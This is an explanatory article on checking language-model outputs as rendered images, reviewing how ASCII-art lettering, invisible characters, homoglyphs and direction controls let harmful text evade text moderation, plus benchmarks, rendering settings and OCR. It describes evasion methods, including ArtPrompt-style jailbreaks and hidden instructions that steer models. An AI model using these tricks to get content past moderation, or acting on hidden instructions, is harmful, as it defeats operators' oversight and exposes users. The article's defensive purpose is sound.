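# Checking model outputs as rendered images rather than token streams

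## Why a text filter and a human reader can see different things

Companies that run language models usually check the models' output before, or shortly after, it reaches the user. As part of this process, called moderation, they look for material they do not want to deliver, such as threats, abuse or instructions for making weapons. Most moderation uses a text check, which runs the output's characters through a word list, a small classifier or a second language model to flag such material.

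In an image check, software called a renderer turns the output's characters, fonts and layout instructions into pixels, roughly as the user's screen would. A second program, the reader, then interprets the picture. The reader may be an OCR (optical character recognition) system, which turns an image of text back into characters; a document-layout model, which finds the blocks, tables and reading order of a page; or a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text.

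The reason to render outputs before checking them is that people read the image, not the underlying string, and the two can carry different messages. Researchers have studied this mismatch mostly in user posts, web pages and documents, and have rarely measured it in language model outputs, so some of the evidence applies only by analogy.

### From token to pixel

A language model produces a series of integers. Each stands for a token, a short run of characters such as a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or several spaces. A program called a tokenizer translates between these integers and characters. Computers store the characters as code points, the numbers the Unicode standard assigns to them. Capital A, for instance, is U+0041 in every font and on every device.

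The Unicode Consortium's *General Structure*, the chapter that explains the standard's design, strictly separates characters from glyphs, the shapes that a font draws for them. Code points exist in memory, on disk or in transmission, while glyphs appear on the screen. The font and its rendering process map characters to glyphs, and the standard leaves that mapping to font makers. The mapping need not be one to one. *How Unicode® Text Makes it to Your Screen* (Hadley, 2023) explains that some characters have no visible glyph, some sequences of characters share a single glyph, and some single characters need several.

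Formats such as HTML include layout instructions in the string as ordinary characters. The browser applies these instructions instead of displaying them, and the renderer then positions each glyph and colours the pixels. According to the Unicode Consortium, plain text represents only content, and no one should expect two rendering processes to make the same string look the same.

Model output passes from tokens to code points to glyphs to pixels, and the human reader sees only the pixels. Text checks work on the earlier stages. A word list works on code points, while a language model acting as moderator works on tokens, and its tokenizer may differ from that of the model that wrote the output. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a paper on weaknesses that arise between the stages of language-model systems, argues that safety controls that begin after tokenization begin too late, because invisible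 code points can open a gap between what the model processes and what the system should assess. It recommends inspecting the raw string alongside a normalized copy, in which software has standardized variant characters and removed control characters, and raising an alert where the two differ. This is sensible, but it moves the check towards the raw code points and still doesn't examine what appears on the screen.

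### A word in asterisks

Here is a harmless output of five lines:

```
*   *  *****
*   *    *
*****    *
*   *    *
*   *  *****
```

Anyone who views the string in a fixed-width font reads HI, but it contains only 26 asterisks, 28 spaces and four line breaks. This is ASCII art, which builds pictures or large letters out of text characters, here with asterisks as the fill characters. It is also spatially encoded content, because its meaning lies in the characters' positions on the page and not in their sequence.

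On the screen, the top two asterisks in the left stem of the H sit one directly above the other. In the string, the second comes thirteen positions after the first, and the third comes eleven positions after the second, because the first line is two characters longer than the second line. Nothing in the string marks the stem's five asterisks as belonging together, so to find the stem, a program has to count from each line break and check that column one holds an asterisk on five consecutive lines.

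Tokenizers merge common runs of characters, which makes shapes drawn in text harder for a model to recognize. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Evading Toxicity Detection with ASCII-art*, show how the tokenizer of Microsoft's Phi-3.5 model handled large letters drawn in hash signs. It split three hashes at the start of a row into two tokens, but combined the next three, after a gap, with a space to make one token. The model therefore received two identical strokes as different integers. Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *ASCIIEval*, hypothesize that this loss of vertical coherence is the main bottleneck for language models on ASCII art.

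Research on a model's internals fits that suspicion. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only integers, so it has to work out its position in the line by adding up the lengths of the tokens so far. It does this accurately enough to wrap text at widths from 15 to 150 characters. But probes trained to recover the position from the model's early layers had a typical error of about five characters, and the two stems of the H above are only four columns apart. The count is probably more precise near the start of a line, where the features that track it cover narrower ranges, but a model that can wrap prose may still not count precisely enough to line up strokes.

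Models can still infer some shapes from tokens. Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found features inside Claude models that respond to the eyes of a face in ASCII art, to the eyes of a face in drawing code, and to prose about eyes in several languages. An @ sign activated the eye feature only when a few preceding lines had established a head. The researchers present this work as preliminary, and faces are among the most familiar patterns in ASCII art. Models have to reconstruct a shape from the string, and their results vary a good deal.

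### Four cases

Set a string beside its picture and ask where a given meaning is visible. There are four possible answers.

| Where the meaning is visible | Harmless example | Text check | Image check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and picture | "Hello" in ordinary letters | Can find it | Can find it |
| Picture only | HI in asterisks | Usually misses it | Can find it, if the reader can interpret the shape |
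| Text only | "Hello" in white type on a white page | Can find it | Cannot find it |
| Neither | A code word that two people agreed on earlier | Misses it | Misses it |

Checking the rendered image is useful when the meaning is visible only in the image. If the text conveys the same meaning, a text check works as well and needs no rendering. If neither conveys the meaning, a moderator needs knowledge from outside the message, which rendering doesn't provide.

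An image check misses meaning that exists only in the text, and a better reader can't fix this because the information never reaches the pixels. Invisible text is harmless only if the next recipient is a person. People paste model outputs into other programs, and other models read them, so a message that looks blank to a person can still steer a machine. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tested whether language models act on instructions in code points that display as nothing, using 270 test cases. OpenAI's models tended to decode one of the two hidden encodings, and Anthropic's tended to decode the other.

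### Encoding tricks

ASCII art is one way to make what a text filter reads differ from what a person sees. Another is to change the code points without changing the picture. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) call the underlying flaw the visualization gap: many different strings can produce the same picture. If *s* and *s′* are two such strings, their rendered pictures *v*(*s*) and *v*(*s′*) are identical, so a person at the screen cannot tell them apart. A text check that recognises *s* may well fail on *s′*.

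Four kinds of character do most of the work. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024), a study of how GPT models cope with disguised source code, describes all of them:

- Invisible characters are code points that draw nothing but still change the string.
- Look-alike letters, or homoglyphs, are different code points with the same or nearly the same glyph, such as the Latin and the Cyrillic *a*.
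- Reordering characters are direction controls, which Unicode provides for scripts that run from right to left, and they make the order on screen differ from the order in memory.
- Deletion characters, such as the backspace, can remove a neighbouring character from the display while both stay in the string.

The same trick can belong in different rows of the table. Invisible characters scattered through an insult leave it legible to a person but may stop a word list from matching it, in which case the insult is picture-only for that list. A sentence written entirely in invisible characters is text-only.

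Whether a trick works also depends on the software that displays the text. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and format code points in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file. It kept 130 that had no visible effect, but warned that some of these might be visible in other software. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tested messages with invisible characters and with homoglyphs over SMS and its successor RCS. Both kinds arrived intact and looked the same on Android and iOS, so the disguise worked on both. These tests used text messages, not chatbot answers, and a chat interface may strip characters that a phone network lets through.

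Defenders can do much to counter these tricks without rendering the text, by deleting invisible characters, mapping homoglyphs to their ordinary counterparts and flagging direction controls in text that doesn't need them. Such cleaning doesn't help with the HI above, because its asterisks, spaces and line breaks are all legitimate characters and are what they appear to be. The argument for image checks therefore rests more on spatially encoded content than on unusual code points.

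### Which outputs, and who wants them to pass

How a model's output string differs from its rendered image depends on the format. In plain chat text the difference is small, apart from encoding tricks and formatting marks that the interface doesn't display. A code block uses a fixed-width font, which ASCII art needs to keep its shape. In a table, a person can read down a column while the string runs along the rows. HTML can hide text, move it, or show it in a different order from the source. SVG, which describes a drawing as a list of shapes and coordinates, can draw a word as lines without containing any of its letters as text. A PDF file places glyphs at positions on a page, and its embedded fonts can pair a code point with the wrong shape.

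Either the user or a third party might want content to slip past a text check. The user might ask the model to lay out a message so that the filter misses it. A third party might rely on the model repeating their text, for instance from a web page, email or document that the user wants summarised. In that case the user is the target and may not know that anything is wrong.

The difference matters for ASCII art because models draw badly. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found that only 12 to 50 per cent of the drawings models produced from descriptions were accurate, depending on the model, and that models interpreted such drawings better than they made them. These were spatial sketches, not lettering, so the figures are at best a rough guide, but they suggest that a user who relies on the model to draw will often get a poor result. A third party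 who supplies the art avoids this problem, since the model only has to copy it.

Berezin and colleagues point to users of the gaming platform Steam and the forum site Reddit who post insults as ASCII art to get around filters. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues applied the idea to language models with ArtPrompt, showing that a request with its forbidden word written in ASCII art could get past a chatbot's safety training.

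### The ToxASCII benchmark

The main evidence that text checks fail on ASCII art is ToxASCII, a benchmark that Berezin and colleagues published in 2025. They took 26 abusive phrases that three annotators had unanimously judged toxic and drew each one in 271 fonts, for a total of 7,046 samples. They picked 269 of the fonts by hand from existing ASCII-art fonts for legibility and made the other two themselves. One of these two builds its letters from the control markers of a model's tokenizer, and the other fills large letters with harmless prose. Every system tested had flagged every phrase in its ordinary spelling, so a miss on the drawn version is due to the layout.

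The language models in the test were told to act as forum moderators and answer "toxic" in borderline cases. The table shows the share of toxic items that selected systems let through, with three older disguises for comparison.

| System | ASCII art, existing fonts | Look-alike characters | Split words | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 4% | 0% | 16% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 12% | 0% | 8% |
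| Google Perspective | 100% | 100% | 28% | 48% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 100% | 100% | 60% | 72% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 | 43% | 52% | 44% | 48% |
| Phi-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first five systems also missed everything in the two custom fonts. Perspective, OpenAI's moderation model and Llama Guard 3 are dedicated moderation tools, and they were already weak against look-alike characters. GPT-4o's result is more informative because it caught nearly all the older disguises but missed every piece of ASCII art. This suggests that general language ability helps a model read altered spelling but not letters drawn as shapes.

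The results in the last two rows reflect over-flagging rather than good detection. Phi-3.5 missed no toxic phrases because it flagged almost everything, including harmless phrases. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are toxic) with recall (the share of toxic items that are flagged), was 0.34. A system that gives the same answer to every item scores 0.33 on this benchmark. Llama 3.2 let through 43 per cent of toxic phrases and scored 0.48, about what random guessing would score on a test set with equal numbers of toxic and harmless items. Berezin and colleagues do not separately report false positive rates (the share of harmless items that a system flags), which would measure the over-flagging directly.

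The language models were also asked to write out the words in the drawings, and none recovered a single phrase. Several answered "hello" or "hello world", presumably because those words are common in ASCII art on the web. Two OCR programs did no better on rendered samples.

Yet the models could often detect ASCII art. Given an even mix of ASCII art and plain text, seven of the nine language models told the two apart with an F1 score above 0.9, and GPT-4o reached 1.00. Detecting ASCII art is much easier than reading it, because the repetitive fill characters and long runs of spaces are recognizable without lining up any columns. When the fill was ordinary prose, GPT-4o's score fell to 0.33, so it could no longer tell the two apart.

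A moderator could use that ability to flag anything that looks like ASCII art for closer inspection. Blocking it outright would be a poor policy, because harmless ASCII art is common in software documentation, command-line tools and forums. Most models would also fail to flag ASCII art when its letters are made of normal sentences.

ToxASCII is limited as evidence about model outputs because its samples are short insults that stand in for user posts, and Berezin and colleagues did not examine what models generate. A text check receives the same string whether a person or a model wrote it, so the failure should carry over to model outputs. The benchmark does not measure how often harmful outputs take this form.

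### Newer models

In *Perceptual Gaps*, Chong (2026) gave ASCII art as plain text to models newer than the 2024 and early 2025 systems in ToxASCII: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-VL and DeepSeek v3.2. The test set held 500 random strings of 7 to 15 letters and digits in more than fifty fonts. No model read any string exactly. Gemini 3 Flash came closest, with an average similarity of 39 per cent between its answers and the right ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 19 per cent and GPT-5.2 about 13.

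The score of zero is less damning than it sounds, because a model that read each character correctly seven times in ten would still get a whole eleven-character string right only about once in fifty. The missing characters in a random string also can't be guessed, whereas an insult is a real word that a model may recognize from half its letters. The similarity scores are the better guide, and they are low. The models ran at their default settings, but Chong also tried the highest reasoning settings on one simple example in the chat versions of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both failed, and Gemini got one character right after more than 145 seconds. There was no human comparison group, so the claim that people find these drawings easy is based only on looking at them.

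Models recognise objects drawn in ASCII better than letters drawn the same way. In *ASCIIBench* (2025), GPT-5-mini classified 61 per cent of ASCII drawings correctly from text alone, and the older GPT-4o about 76 per cent. GPT-5 scored 56 per cent on the multiple-choice questions of Jia and colleagues, where people scored about 98. A drawing of a cat has local clues, such as whiskers or ears, that a model can pick up from a few neighbouring characters, whereas a large letter H made of asterisks has almost none.

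This evidence suggests that the weakness persisted beyond at least one generation of models. The models Chong tested all date from 2025, and later ones may read such lettering better, so the zero result does not show a lasting limit. Chong also tested only reading, not moderation. A text check built on one of these models might flag a drawing it cannot read because the drawing looks suspicious, but it would then flag harmless drawings too.

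## Turning the output into an image

An image check starts by rendering the output as the user will see it. Most published rendering methods come from work on long documents, which vision-language models can often read with fewer tokens as images than as text. These methods are useful because they specify their settings, but their designers tuned them for prose, and several would ruin a picture made of characters.

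### From string to page

The renderer needs the complete output or a finished block, such as a code block, a table or an HTML page. Half a block can look quite different from the whole. In HTML, for instance, a style rule near the bottom can hide or move everything above it.

The renderer then has to handle characters that draw nothing but affect where others go. A tab moves the text after it to the next tab stop, and tab stops may be four or eight columns apart, depending on the software. The renderer also has to apply the direction controls described earlier, so Boucher and colleagues call for a rendering engine that fully supports control characters and text that runs in both directions.

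Spaces need the same care. The pipeline in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* (2026), a study of how much text models can read from an image, treats several spaces in a row as a paragraph break. That works for prose, but it would split the first line of the HI in the previous section into three and destroy both letters.

The image also depends on whether the renderer applies Markdown. Standard Markdown turns a line that contains only asterisks and spaces, with at least three asterisks, into a horizontal rule, and all five lines of the HI drawing qualify. A chat window that applies Markdown will therefore show five horizontal rules, unless the drawing is in a code block, where the user will see HI. A renderer that skips Markdown draws HI either way, so the check may flag a word that nobody saw. If the renderer applies Markdown but the user's interface doesn't, the check misses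 a word that the user can read.

### Font, width and colour

Columns line up in a monospaced (fixed-width) font but not in a proportional one, whose characters differ in width. Arial's space is about 0.28 of the font size wide and its asterisk about 0.39. At a font size of 20 pixels, the right stem of the H starts about 24 pixels from the margin on the first line, after one asterisk and three spaces, and about 31 pixels from it on the third line, after four asterisks. The H is still recognizable, but the error grows along the line, and forty asterisks are nearly 90 pixels wider than forty spaces.

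*FocusVTC* (2026), a method for compressing text into images, chose DejaVu Sans after comparing 15 fonts, and *VTC-R1* (2026), a similar method for long reasoning, uses it too. DejaVu Sans is proportional, so using it for moderation would misalign most ASCII art. The check should use a monospaced font where the user's interface does. Elsewhere it should use the interface's own font, since a drawing that is unrecognizable on the user's screen does no harm there.

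Fonts can also lack characters or draw them wrongly. *VTC-R1* switched to DejaVu Sans because an earlier pipeline's default font could draw some mathematical symbols incorrectly. *OpticalRAG* (2026), which stores retrieved documents as images, stops with an error if its font is missing. This is a sound rule for a check too, because a silent substitution could replace a monospaced font with a proportional one. The operator then has to decide how to handle outputs that the system cannot draw.

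The width of the page determines where lines wrap. *RAGOCR* (2026), another method for retrieved documents, calculates the number of characters that fit on a line, *M*, from the width of the image *w*, the margin *m* on each side and the average width of a character *c*:

*M* = (*w* − 2*m*) / *c*, rounded down

*OpticalRAG* uses images 640 pixels wide with 20-pixel margins and an estimated character width of 9 pixels, so a line holds at most 66 characters (*M* = 66). An 80-column drawing is too wide for this. If its lines wrap after column 66, the last 14 columns of each row land on a separate line between the rows of the picture. *VISTA-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand text in images, uses a width of 800 pixels, but with 60-pixel side margins and 10-pixel characters, only 68 characters fit on a line. The pipeline in *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* chooses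 a line width that makes the image roughly square, so the same drawing could come out whole in a long message and broken in a short one.

When a chat interface lets long lines in a code block scroll sideways, as many do, the renderer can leave those lines unwrapped and make the page wide enough to fit them. Ordinary paragraphs wrap to fit the user's window, which is much narrower on a phone than on a laptop, so no single image matches every screen. A later section discusses how people can exploit such differences.

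Colour is simple for plain text, and both *OpticalRAG* and *FocusVTC* draw black on white. For HTML, the renderer has to keep the document's own colours, or the image will show white-on-white text that the user can't see. White text with no background set is invisible in a light theme but visible in a dark one, so a thorough check would render the output in both themes.

### Rasteriser or browser

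A text rasteriser is a short program that wraps the output text and draws its characters on a blank canvas. *How Much Information Can a Vision Token Hold?* builds one with the Python Imaging Library. The alternative is to load the output as a page in a headless browser, which runs without a window, and save a screenshot.

A rasteriser is accurate enough for plain text in a code block, where the layout is rows and columns. It can't lay out HTML or apply a stylesheet, and a simple one may mishandle scripts such as Arabic, in which letters change shape depending on the letters next to them. A browser does all of this and can load the chat product's stylesheet, so its image should be closer to what the user sees.

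*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) is a tool that looks for hidden instructions in documents. For an HTML document, it renders the page in a browser using Playwright, a library for controlling browsers, and then crops the image to the area of each piece of text. Cropping works for sentences, but an image check has to keep the whole page because a large letter may spread over many separate pieces of text.

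The rasteriser should be much faster, since it doesn't have to start a browser or work out a page layout, but published timings don't isolate the difference. Murray reports an average of about 44 seconds per document for a mixed set of PDF and HTML files on a 2021 laptop, but that includes the tool's other steps, such as OCR and the search for suspicious phrases. A service could save some time by keeping a browser running between checks.

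The rasteriser is also easier to isolate. It draws characters and never executes anything in the output, so the main risk is a bug in the code that handles fonts. A browser may run scripts and fetch images from other servers, and the HTML it loads comes from a model that a user or third party may have steered. Fetching an image could reveal to an outsider that the check is running, or leak data through the image's address. The operator can turn off scripts and network access, set a time limit and discard the browser's state after each check. These precautions reduce fidelity somewhat, because a page that loads its font from the web or draws with a script will then look different to the reader than it does to the user.

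It makes sense for most services to use a rasteriser for plain text and code blocks, which need little layout, and a locked-down browser for HTML and SVG.

### Cutting the page into images

Many models that read text from images accept only one image size, which Boucher and colleagues call the canvas dimension. Shrinking a text that is too long for the canvas makes its characters too small to recognise well, so the system has to split the text into chunks, read each one separately and combine the results.

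Boucher and colleagues use the phrase "uncharted backwaters of the" to illustrate the choices of where to cut text. A cut through a letter makes the text recognizer fail. A cut between letters in "backwaters" keeps each letter whole but separates some from the neighbouring letters that help the recognizer predict what comes next. Cutting between words is probably best, though the system must still ignore the white space that the canvas edges add.

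Large letters make it harder to split a long output into images, because a cut between two lines of text can go through a letter. If each image holds 25 lines, a letter seven lines high that starts on line 22 has its top four lines in one image and its bottom three in the next. Repeating the last six lines of each image at the top of the next one ensures that every seven-line letter appears whole at least once. In general, the overlap has to be one line less than the height of the tallest letter. With a six-line overlap, each further image adds 19 new lines instead of 25, so a long output needs about a third more images. Where the output has blank lines, cutting there avoids the extra images.

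Boucher and colleagues call such engineering details "pseudo-hyperparameters" of the model. They argue that anyone who provides such a model must document its text rendering, chunking and canvas handling along with its architecture and weights. *OpticalRAG* shows how easily set-ups with the same name can differ. Its library defaults put about 25 lines of 65 characters on a page, but the released program overrides these to fit 31 lines of 66 characters, about a quarter more text on the same canvas.

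Such differences can change results a good deal. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in documents, rendered the documents as images and measured how often the model Qwen3-VL-8B followed them. When the instruction was to replace the answer with a fixed phrase, enlarging the font from 20 to 32 pixels raised the rate by more than 25 percentage points, as did widening the page from 704 to 1,280 pixels. The experiment was about hijacking a model rather than moderating one, but it gives good reason to distrust a detection rate reported without its rendering settings.

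### Why one scale may not be enough

For example, a code block might have 80 columns and 25 lines, with 10 by 20 pixels for each character. It contains a large letter seven columns wide and seven lines high. The table gives the sizes in pixels, as drawn and after shrinking the image to a fifth of its width and height.

| | Full scale | One-fifth scale |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 800 × 500 | 160 × 100 |
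| One fill character | 10 × 20 | 2 × 4 |
| The large letter | 70 × 140 | 14 × 28 |

At full scale the fill characters are legible. This matters little if they are asterisks, but if they spell out harmless prose, as in one of the two custom fonts in ToxASCII, the reader may transcribe the prose and overlook the large letter they form. At one-fifth scale each fill character has only eight pixels, too few to tell most letters apart, so the prose blurs into a grey texture. The large letter is still readable at 14 by 28 pixels. Any ordinary sentences in the same block also become illegible, so a check that has to catch both large letters and ordinary text may need both scales.

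The one-fifth scale is only an example. The H in the earlier HI is five columns by five lines, so it shrinks to 10 by 20 pixels, the size of an ordinary character at full scale. Letters drawn in thin outline may fade at that size, while much larger ones may need to shrink further before the reader recognises them as letters. Averaging neighbouring pixels during shrinking turns the fill into an even grey, but keeping only every fifth pixel can lose whole strokes.

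The reader's software may rescale the image again. In its font tests, *FocusVTC* used an image processor that adjusts both sides to multiples of 32 pixels and allows at most 525,312 pixels. The 800 by 500 image has 400,000 pixels, which is under the limit. At double the width and height, it would have 1.6 million pixels, and the processor would have to shrink each side to about 57 per cent, undoing most of the enlargement.

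*FocusVTC* also pairs its standard page, at 72 dots per inch, with a version at 144 dots per inch that has the same layout and coordinates. The pairing is meant for reading prose efficiently, but a moderator could also use it to find a suspicious shape in the small image and then inspect the same area in the larger one. The section on vision-language models discusses how much resolution affects detection.

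### Outputs that arrive in pieces

Chat services usually stream an answer as the model writes it, but a shape is complete only when its last lines arrive. The top line of the H, two asterisks with three spaces between them, could also begin an M, an N or a U. The system therefore has to hold the block back until it is complete, check it after the user has seen it, or show it and retract it later.

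Text checks face a milder version of this problem. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes a choice between added delay and an "exposure window" in which the user may already have seen unsafe content. Researchers have shortened that window by judging unfinished text. The monitor in *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) scored above 0.95 on F1 after reading, on average, the first 18 per cent of a response's tokens. For a letter drawn across seven lines of text, 18 per cent is little more than the top line.

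These monitors also depend on harmful words. Li and colleagues trained theirs on labels that mark the nouns, verbs and adjectives in harmful sentences, and the streaming classifier in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) judges each token as the model generates it. A word drawn in asterisks contains no harmful tokens. Kavumba and colleagues instead train a model, StreamGuard, to forecast how harmful the likely continuations of an unfinished answer would be. Its largest version intervened on time in 92.6 per cent of 813 unsafe responses. Forecasting works for prose because the start of a sentence limits how it can end, but it would probably help little with drawings, since the first line gives much less indication of the rest.

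Commercial services publish similar designs, all for text. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that checks each chunk before sending it and an optional mode that sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once it finds a violation. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes the same choice. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* describes the opposite default, which sends chunks before checking them. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes a default that waits for all checks to finish, and warns that violating content may appear briefly in streaming mode.

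Most of these systems divide the stream by length, which suits sentences better than shapes because a boundary can fall in the middle of a letter drawn across several lines. In a block of 80-column lines, a seven-line letter spans 493 characters of the string, counting line breaks. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets a default interval of 50 characters between checks, less than one such line. NVIDIA uses chunks of 200 tokens and carries over 50 from the previous chunk, which helps with split sentences but may be too short for a tall letter. In its optional mode, Microsoft promises a warning within about 1,000 characters of the violation, or roughly twelve full lines.

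An image check would do better to divide the stream by block. The *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* for Drupal, a system that runs websites, already does this for text. When a start marker appears, the filter holds back everything up to the matching stop marker, then processes the whole passage at once. An image check could use the marks that open and close a code block in the same way, so that prose would flow as usual and each code block would appear in one piece after its check. By default, the filter holds at most 8,192 bytes and processes whatever it has when it reaches that cap. A block of 80 by 25 plain characters takes about 2,000 bytes and fits easily, but a long SVG file or web page may not, and the check would then run on an incomplete image.

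Drawings outside code blocks have no such markers. This matters less in an interface that renders Markdown, because runs of spaces usually collapse and ruin the drawing. In a plain-text interface, the system could start holding text when several lines in a row look like ASCII art. Language models often recognise ASCII art even when they can't read it.

Checking late is easier to add to an existing service, but it only limits the damage. Microsoft advises developers who choose its faster mode to remove offending text that the user has already seen, but the user may have copied it by then. The drawing can also stay in the conversation that the model receives on its next turn. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* tells developers to remove or rephrase the offending turn, or clear the history, after a classifier stops an answer midway, because the refusals will otherwise continue. A late image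 check would need a similar clean-up.

The operator also needs a rule for checks that don't finish. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, a request still completes without filtering if the filter is down or can't finish in time, and the response includes an error message to that effect. An image check that followed the same rule would most often miss large, complicated pages, which take longest to draw and have the most room to hide something. It is safer to withhold code blocks and HTML until the check succeeds.

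## Reading the image with OCR and document-layout models

OCR is the easiest reader to add to an existing service because it returns a string, which the service's text check already accepts. It undoes most encoding tricks but does little against ASCII art, since it recognizes characters, not the shapes they form.

### From pixels back to characters

Tesseract, a free OCR program that several of the studies below use, works line by line. According to *An end-to-end Optical Character Recognition approach for ultra-low-resolution printed text images* (2021), it first segments the page and extracts the lines of text. It then scales each line to a height of 36 pixels and passes it to a neural network, which outputs a sequence of characters. The program returns the text with a confidence score for each word.

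*Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) explains that modern OCR models take an image of variable size and output the sequence of characters in it. Tesseract's network does this without first cutting the line into letters. At each small step along the line, it gives a probability to every character and to a blank. A rule called connectionist temporal classification then merges repeated labels and drops the blanks. If the most likely labels are c, c, blank, a, t, t, the result is "cat". A blank between two identical letters keeps them separate, so "l, blank, l" gives "ll".

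The system then joins the lines and gives the string to a word list, a classifier or a language model. *VBSF* (2025), a spam filter, for example, renders each email, reads the image with Tesseract and passes the text to ordinary spam classifiers. The paper compares this with running the same classifiers on the HTML source of 7,809 emails. With the OCR text, accuracy was one or two percentage points higher than with the HTML for four of the six classifiers, the same for one, and 96 per cent instead of 80 for the last, a support vector machine.

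Some of that gain may come from removing the tags that fill HTML source rather than from reading the image, and a program that only stripped out the tags might have helped as much. The designers also added spam tricks to only a few of the emails, so the results are weak evidence of how well OCR handles disguised text.

The complete *VBSF* system, which adds a classifier that judges the image directly, reaches 98.3 per cent accuracy. Its reported false positive rate is 1.2 per cent and its false negative rate is 0.5 per cent. These three figures add up to 100, so the error rates appear to be shares of all emails. If the test set had the same mix as the collection, the filter wrongly flagged about 2.3 per cent of harmless emails, nearly twice the reported figure.

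### The defence in *Bad Characters*

In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) proposed OCR as a general defence for language-processing models. They showed that invisible characters, look-alike letters, reordering characters and deletion characters could all mislead such models. One target was Facebook's English-to-French translation model, for which they used 500 disguised sentences per technique.

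To test the defence, they ran the same sentences through an extra stage before translation. A Python script resolved the control sequences, and the Pillow library drew the text in Unifont, a font with very wide Unicode coverage. Tesseract, tuned on Unifont, read the image and its output went to the translation model. The defence stopped every attack that used invisible, reordering or deletion characters, and most of those that used look-alikes.

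The OCR defence also lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one, by 6.2 per cent on undisguised sentences, because Tesseract sometimes misread clean text. Tesseract misread look-alike characters more often, so the defence weakened as a sentence contained more of them. Boucher and colleagues expected better OCR to reduce the loss of translation quality.

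Both the script and the OCR contributed to the perfect scores. The script resolves control sequences before drawing the text, which puts reordered text into its visible order and removes deleted characters. A text check can do similar cleaning without an image. The researchers had also built the attacks in advance against the undefended model. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher and colleagues later attacked a pipeline that included OCR and misled the OCR with accent marks, which a later section covers.

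Tuning Tesseract to a single font, as the researchers did with Unifont, is harder in content moderation. The translation model's users never saw the rendered image, so the researchers could pick any font. An image check has to match the user's font, so an operator with several interfaces would have to tune the OCR for several fonts or accept more errors.

### Odd spellings come back odd

OCR restores a disguised word only if the substitute characters look almost exactly like the letters they replace. An English OCR program reads a Cyrillic *a* as the Latin letter, so a word list can match the word again. But people can also read many substitutes that look clearly different from the original letters, and OCR doesn't restore those words.

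*Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* (Seth, Stureborg et al., 2023) gives the example of "Mex!(0", which most people can read as "Mexico". TrOCR, an OCR model from Microsoft, returns "Mex!(0" unchanged. It has read the image correctly, but the text check gets the same string it would have had without OCR. Seth and colleagues add that developers train OCR models only on meaningful text, so the models don't learn to tell nonsense from a heavily altered word.

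They then trained TrOCR on crowd workers' judgments to predict whether an altered word was still legible, and it reached an F1 score of 0.91. But the model receives both the original and altered words, and a moderator doesn't know the original. A word list could supply candidates, though comparing every odd word with every entry would be slow and probably produce false positives.

A simpler remedy is to check the extracted text with a language model instead of a conventional classifier. GPT-4o outperformed Google's Perspective on altered spellings in ToxASCII, which suggests that a language model is more likely to interpret an odd spelling correctly when OCR passes it through unchanged.

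A related, partly spatial trick in Chinese is to replace a character with its visible components, so that 加 ("add") becomes 力口. A person sees the two parts as one slightly wide character, but an OCR program that transcribes faithfully should return two. When Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested such forms in *SinoGlyphBench*, two annotators recovered the original character in 99 per cent of 1,144 attempts, without any context.

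Wang and colleagues then gave disguised posts to 12 language models and vision-language models, as text and, where the model allowed it, as images. Disguising the posts raised the models' miss rate on harmful posts by 6.1 percentage points and their false-alarm rate on harmless posts by 4.7 points. These figures combine text and image inputs and include no dedicated OCR program. Wang and colleagues note that an image may preserve shapes that a tokenizer handles badly, but may also add reading errors before the model judges the post.

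### OCR that guesses

Since *Bad Characters* was published, many developers have built OCR on vision-language models. These systems turn the image into visual tokens, and a language model generates the text from them. The language model relies on learned patterns of which words usually follow which when the image is unclear, and sometimes even when the image is clear.

Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, measured this by rendering pages of random letter strings, which a language model can't guess from context. In its most compressed mode, DeepSeek-OCR's precision was 88 per cent on ordinary text and about 20 per cent on random text. In a mode with more visual tokens, it was 98 per cent on ordinary text and 62 per cent on random text. Other systems that go straight from image to text lost 40 to 60 points on random text, with HunyuanOCR near the top of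 that range and Qwen2.5-VL 7B in the middle. PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional pipeline that finds lines of text and then recognises them, lost only 4.9 points and scored about 90 per cent.

Guessing at words can help or hurt moderation. DeepSeek-OCR turned "ayreadl" into "already", and the same kind of correction might restore a misspelled insult so that a word list catches it. But it also turned "eepetadr", a scramble of "repeated", into "expected", and "Squeaker" into "Square". An OCR model that replaces odd words with common ones can turn a harmful message into a harmless transcript, and the text check can't detect the change. It seems safer to have the OCR copy what is on the screen and leave interpretation to the text check, and on these results that favours a conventional pipeline.

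However, pipelines can fail at an earlier step. MinerU, another pipeline in the same comparison, scored under 10 per cent on random text because it treated the whole image as a single text box.

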